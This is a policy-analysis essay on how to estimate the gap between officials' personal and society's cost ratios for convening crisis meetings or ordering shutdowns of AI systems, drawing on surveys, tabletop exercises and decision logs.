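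An analyst who inferred a cost ratio from equal reactions would get the figures in the last column, which depend only on the chance of a black ball. If the danger were real in one report out of 1,000, equal reactions would imply a ratio of 999. A panel that compared warning systems by their error rates could therefore produce a large social cost ratio that did not measure its values.

The experiment doesn't show that every panel would fail. Its participants chose between hints in a single session of about 45 minutes, whereas a panel could spend days discussing what the losses mean. The participants' offers for hints were also close to the theoretical value on average. Ugarov and colleagues cite research in which medical professionals made better decisions when they saw expected numbers of cases instead of conditional probabilities. A panel could likewise compare a system that triggers 300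 needless meetings and misses no serious breach with one that triggers 50 needless meetings and misses one serious breach.

Organisers can also test the panel's answers. They could repeat the question with a different base rate, which should leave the cost ratio unchanged, or add an irrelevant detail, as the experiment did. When all the gremlins were honest and the hint was "white", 5% of participants bought protection. After the same hint, 28% bought protection if the group also included a gremlin that always said "black", even though only an honest gremlin could have said "white". Organisers should give little weight to ratios from people who fail such tests.

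### Step 3: Estimate the official's cost ratio

Suppose a duty officer would convene the meeting at a probability of 1 in 13, or 7.7%, which implies a cost ratio of 12. The gap is ln(500/12), or 3.7. This officer would wait on a report with a 5% chance of being serious, even though society's expected loss is $5 million from waiting and $190,000 from holding the meeting.

The answer alone doesn't show why the officer waits. A survey of officials who might hold the post could therefore ask each of them two things: at what probability they would convene, and at what probability they would want a colleague to. For the question about their own decision, the survey would tell a random half that the record will name them, and the other half that it won't. The answers might look like this:

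| Threshold | Probability | Implied cost ratio | Distance from the row above, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's, from Step 2 | 0.2% | 500 | – |
| The official's, for a colleague | 1% | 99 | 1.6 |
| The official's own, unnamed | 4% | 24 | 1.4 |
| The official's own, named | 7.7% | 12 | 0.7 |

The last distance, between named and unnamed officials, is the effect of attribution. This comparison is the most reliable because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in experience and beliefs. It is also the narrowest, because it leaves out personal costs that unnamed officials may still worry about, such as irritating a minister.

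The difference between an unnamed official's own threshold and the one they give for a colleague reflects those other personal costs. The same person answers both questions, so their beliefs about how much good the meeting would do cancel out. But people may expect more courage of others than of themselves. If the colleague works in the same agency, the official may also expect to share the blame for the colleague's mistakes, which would make the difference too small. Asking about someone in a similar post elsewhere would reduce this problem.

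The remaining 1.6 comes from a disagreement about society's costs. These officials think a missed meeting matters less to society than the experts and the panel think it does, and better information might change their minds. Personal costs therefore account for at most 2.1 of the total distance of 3.7 in this example. However, officials who care about the public will have counted some of society's losses in their answers, so the purely personal ratio may be below 12 and the full gap above 3.7.

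Researchers could also tell some officials in the survey that an inquiry will follow every needless meeting, and others that one will follow every missed breach. Comparing the effects would show which kind of inquiry moves the threshold further.

Officials may be more willing to answer such questions than expected. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, meaning that they protected the decision-maker instead of doing what was best for the organisation. The average answer was 2.5, and 80% of the managers admitted to at least one. Participation was voluntary, and many invitations depended on a superior forwarding them. The researchers think the true number is probably higher, since managers who feared bad results may not have passed the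 invitation on.

This question measures how common defensive decisions are, but not how much harm they do or whether they make alarms too rare or too frequent. To find the direction, a follow-up question could ask whether the best option would have been more or less cautious. Managers' answers also depend on the situation described. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), a scenario experiment with 315 managers, found that defensive decisions became more common when the team was an unsafe place to admit mistakes and its leader also lacked authenticity. Neither study measured thresholds.

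The survey would need a fair number of officials. If their thresholds vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the standard error of the attribution effect would be 0.3 with 100 officials split into two equal groups, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.7. With 20 officials, the standard error would be about 0.7, as large as the effect. Small countries may not have 100 suitable officials and might have to pool their results with other countries.

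### Step 4: Compare the answers with behaviour

Exercises can test whether officials do what they say they would, but the AI exercises published so far reveal little about thresholds. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played members of a National Security Council committee advising the US president on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and later turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. The committee had already convened, so nobody had to decide whether to call the meeting. Notetakers mainly recorded the issues participants discussed and the capabilities and plans they wanted, which is not enough to reconstruct each person's threshold.

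*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Uncertainty about the threshold became one of the main problems, because participants had no agreed triggers for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This suggests that even senior officials have no settled threshold for such events, although the published summary gives no probabilities.

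CISA's 2024 exercise is harder to learn from because the agency did not disclose the incident it simulated, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes as standard practice. The scenario in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* is closer to what an analyst would need because it began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company.

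An exercise to measure thresholds would start before the meeting. Each official would work alone through a series of reports, entering a probability of serious danger after each one and then choosing whether to convene. Suppose an official enters 1%, 3%, 6% and 10%, and convenes only at 10%. The official's threshold then lies between 6% and 10%, which puts the cost ratio between 9 and 16, consistent with a survey answer of 12. The technology is simple. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) reports that teams in such exercises answer common prompts independently and sometimes submit their responses through digital systems, which could also keep a log.

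The scenarios should vary, because an official may react differently to criminals than to a malfunction. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) distinguishes AI cyber crises by whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether a human approves the decisive action, which gives eight scenarios. The organisers could write two versions of each, one in which the danger is real and one in which it isn't, so that they can calculate hit and false-alarm rates.

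Those rates matter because personal accountability can change more than the threshold. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and would be the natural place to start designing such a test. The research project Accountable Governance describes one experiment in which professional regulators and students judged cases with conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability may help regulators recall information accurately and avoid giving too much weight to whatever they read last. Officials who know the record will name them might therefore read the evidence better, which would raise d′.

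Pressure can also move the threshold and leave d′ almost unchanged. In an experiment reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants searched images for signs of cancer and received invented feedback on their performance. Those told they were doing badly missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, but were hardly any better at telling images with cancer from images without it. If an AI exercise counted only how often officials convened, its results could not show whether pressure had improved their judgement or mainly lowered their threshold.

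It is less clear whether people's thresholds stay the same across settings. In *Fire alarm or false alarm?!*, Catherwood, Edgar and colleagues (2012) tested firefighters in two training exercises by asking them whether statements about an incident were true or false. In both exercises, some firefighters leaned towards misses and others towards false alarms, although the two groups understood the incident about equally well. The study left open whether an individual's tendency would carry over to other situations. An official who convenes readily in a classroom exercise might not do so at night if it meant waking a minister.

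Participants may also ignore the pressure that organisers try to create. In one study in *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?*, the attempt to make participants feel accountable failed. Organisers should ask participants after the exercise whether they believed anyone would hold them to account, because they will need to know this if they find no effect of attribution.

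Logs of real decisions are the best check, though they take time to build up. For every incoming report, the duty officer would note the probability of serious danger before deciding what to do, then note the decision and the time. Otherwise, an officer who had already decided to wait could enter 0.1% to make the wait look reasonable, and the log would show no gap. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations in 2026 suggest that a busy government might receive enough reports to learn something within a year or two.

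### How wide is the range for the meeting?

Suppose the surveys and exercises show that officials' cost ratios lie between 4 and 40, and the social cost ratio is between 50 and 5,000. The gap then ranges from ln(50/40), or 0.2, to ln(5,000/4), or 7.1. At the lower end, the official's threshold is 2.4% and society's is 2.0%, a difference too small to matter. At the upper end, the official's threshold is 20% and society's is 0.02%.

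The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, but the gap is positive throughout its range, because even the lowest social ratio exceeds the highest personal one. If these figures were real, the government would know that its officials were likely to convene too late and that any modest step to make convening less risky for them would help, but not how large a step to take.

Combining the extremes of both ranges probably exaggerates the uncertainty. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors were unrelated and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the gap would have a 90% chance of lying between about 1.1 and 6.3. But the errors may well be related, for instance because officials who take part in the exercises might also advise on the losses.

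At a threshold of 0.2%, officials would meet after almost every report that nobody can quickly dismiss. With 100 such reports a year, needless meetings would cost about $20 million, which is worthwhile if an early meeting averts a $100 million loss at least once every five years. But two meetings a week might exhaust senior officials. If that raised the true cost of a needless meeting to $1 million, the social cost ratio would fall to 100 and the gap to 2.1.

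### An order to shut down a widely used system

The same procedure gives a much less precise answer for an order to switch off a widely used AI system for three days. Suppose a needless shutdown would cost users and businesses between $1 billion and $4 billion, and a justified one would avert a loss of between $2 billion and $50 billion. The social cost ratio is then between 0.5 and 50, with a geometric midpoint of 5. Society's threshold is about 17% at that midpoint, but could be anywhere from 2% to 67%.

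Officials' cost ratios may also vary more for a shutdown than for a meeting, because a shutdown hurts powerful interests. In the European exercises, the state had publicly backed and funded the company behind FlowGPT. According to Shamir and colleagues, acting against the company meant admitting a governance failure and accepting political and economic damage. An official in that position might lose as much from a needless shutdown as from a miss, which gives a ratio of 1. Another official might face prosecution if people died but little more than a reprimand for a needless shutdown, which could give a ratio of 20.

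With a social cost ratio of 5, the gap is 1.6 for the first official and −1.4 for the second. The first would shut the system down too late and the second too readily, but averaging their answers would make it look as if there were hardly any problem. Across the full ranges, the gap runs from −3.7 to 3.9. A government that relied on this estimate to make shutdowns less risky for officials might therefore make the error worse.

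Better knowledge of whether a shutdown would work could narrow the range. Smith and colleagues report that participants in all four American exercises questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of affected systems at all. If an order had only a one in five chance of averting a $10 billion loss, its expected benefit would fall to $2 billion, the social cost ratio would fall to 1, and society's threshold would rise to 50%. The first official's gap would then disappear, while the second's would widen to −3.0.

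A smaller action can also make the sign of the gap clear. Suppose officials could order the company to block one capability for a day. This would cost $50 million if the order proved needless and avert $5 billion in losses if the danger were real. The social cost ratio would be 100, well above both officials' ratios for a full shutdown. Their ratios might also rise, since people would complain less about a smaller disruption, but they would have to rise at least fivefold to reverse the sign.

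### Can anyone trust such an estimate?

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate. The gap does not depend on that rate, so the missing record mainly makes it hard to judge how much closing the gap would achieve. There is some evidence from smaller incidents. Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria on ten real ones, including a state-sponsored cyberattack and an alleged ricin plot. Five met the criteria for escalation, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. Such cases could help experts estimate what an early meeting would avert. Their estimates for shutdowns would mostly be guesses, so the range should be wide.

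People also disagree about how large the losses could be, and some think that AI could end human civilisation. They can still agree on the sign of the gap for convening a meeting, because it depends only on whether meeting early would avert more than a minimum loss. If a needless meeting costs $200,000 and no official's ratio exceeds 40, the gap is positive when an early meeting averts more than $8 million. Someone who fears extinction and someone who expects nothing worse than ordinary cybercrime could both accept that it would avert that much.

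The shutdown estimate fails if the possible loss has no upper limit, because any probability above zero would then justify a shutdown, and the social cost ratio would have no upper limit either. Others argue that halting AI would sacrifice enormous benefits or let a rival country take the lead, so the harm from a false alarm may have no agreed limit either. Counting only the losses that a shutdown could avert helps a little. If a panel is still divided, an analyst should report a separate gap for each view, because an average would not represent anyone's view.

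An official might also say 7.7% because official probabilities have been exaggerated in the past, rather than because of career worries. The survey can state a probability, but it can't make officials believe it. This problem mostly doesn't affect the two comparisons that measure personal costs. An official who thinks every stated probability is ten times too high will discount it both for a colleague's decision and for their own, and random assignment spreads such officials across the named and unnamed groups. The problem does affect the comparison with society's threshold, so the total distance of 3.7 is less trustworthy than the part due to personal costs.

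The most serious objection is that officials may not act as they say they would, because they don't risk dismissal or prosecution in a survey or exercise. Most would want to appear ready to put the public first, so the estimated gap for the meeting is probably too small. Its sign would reverse only if their true cost ratio were more than 500 instead of 12, an error by a factor of over 40 in the less likely direction. For a shutdown, an error by a factor of two or three could be enough to reverse the sign.

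The size of the gap remains open to this objection in both cases until analysts can compare the survey answers with real decisions. They could make the comparison stricter by first publishing a forecast, for example that duty officers will convene after fewer than one in ten of the reports they rate between 1% and 5%. If the logs then showed that officers convened after half of those reports, the survey's ratio of 12 would be wrong, and the analysts would have to estimate the gap from the decisions instead.
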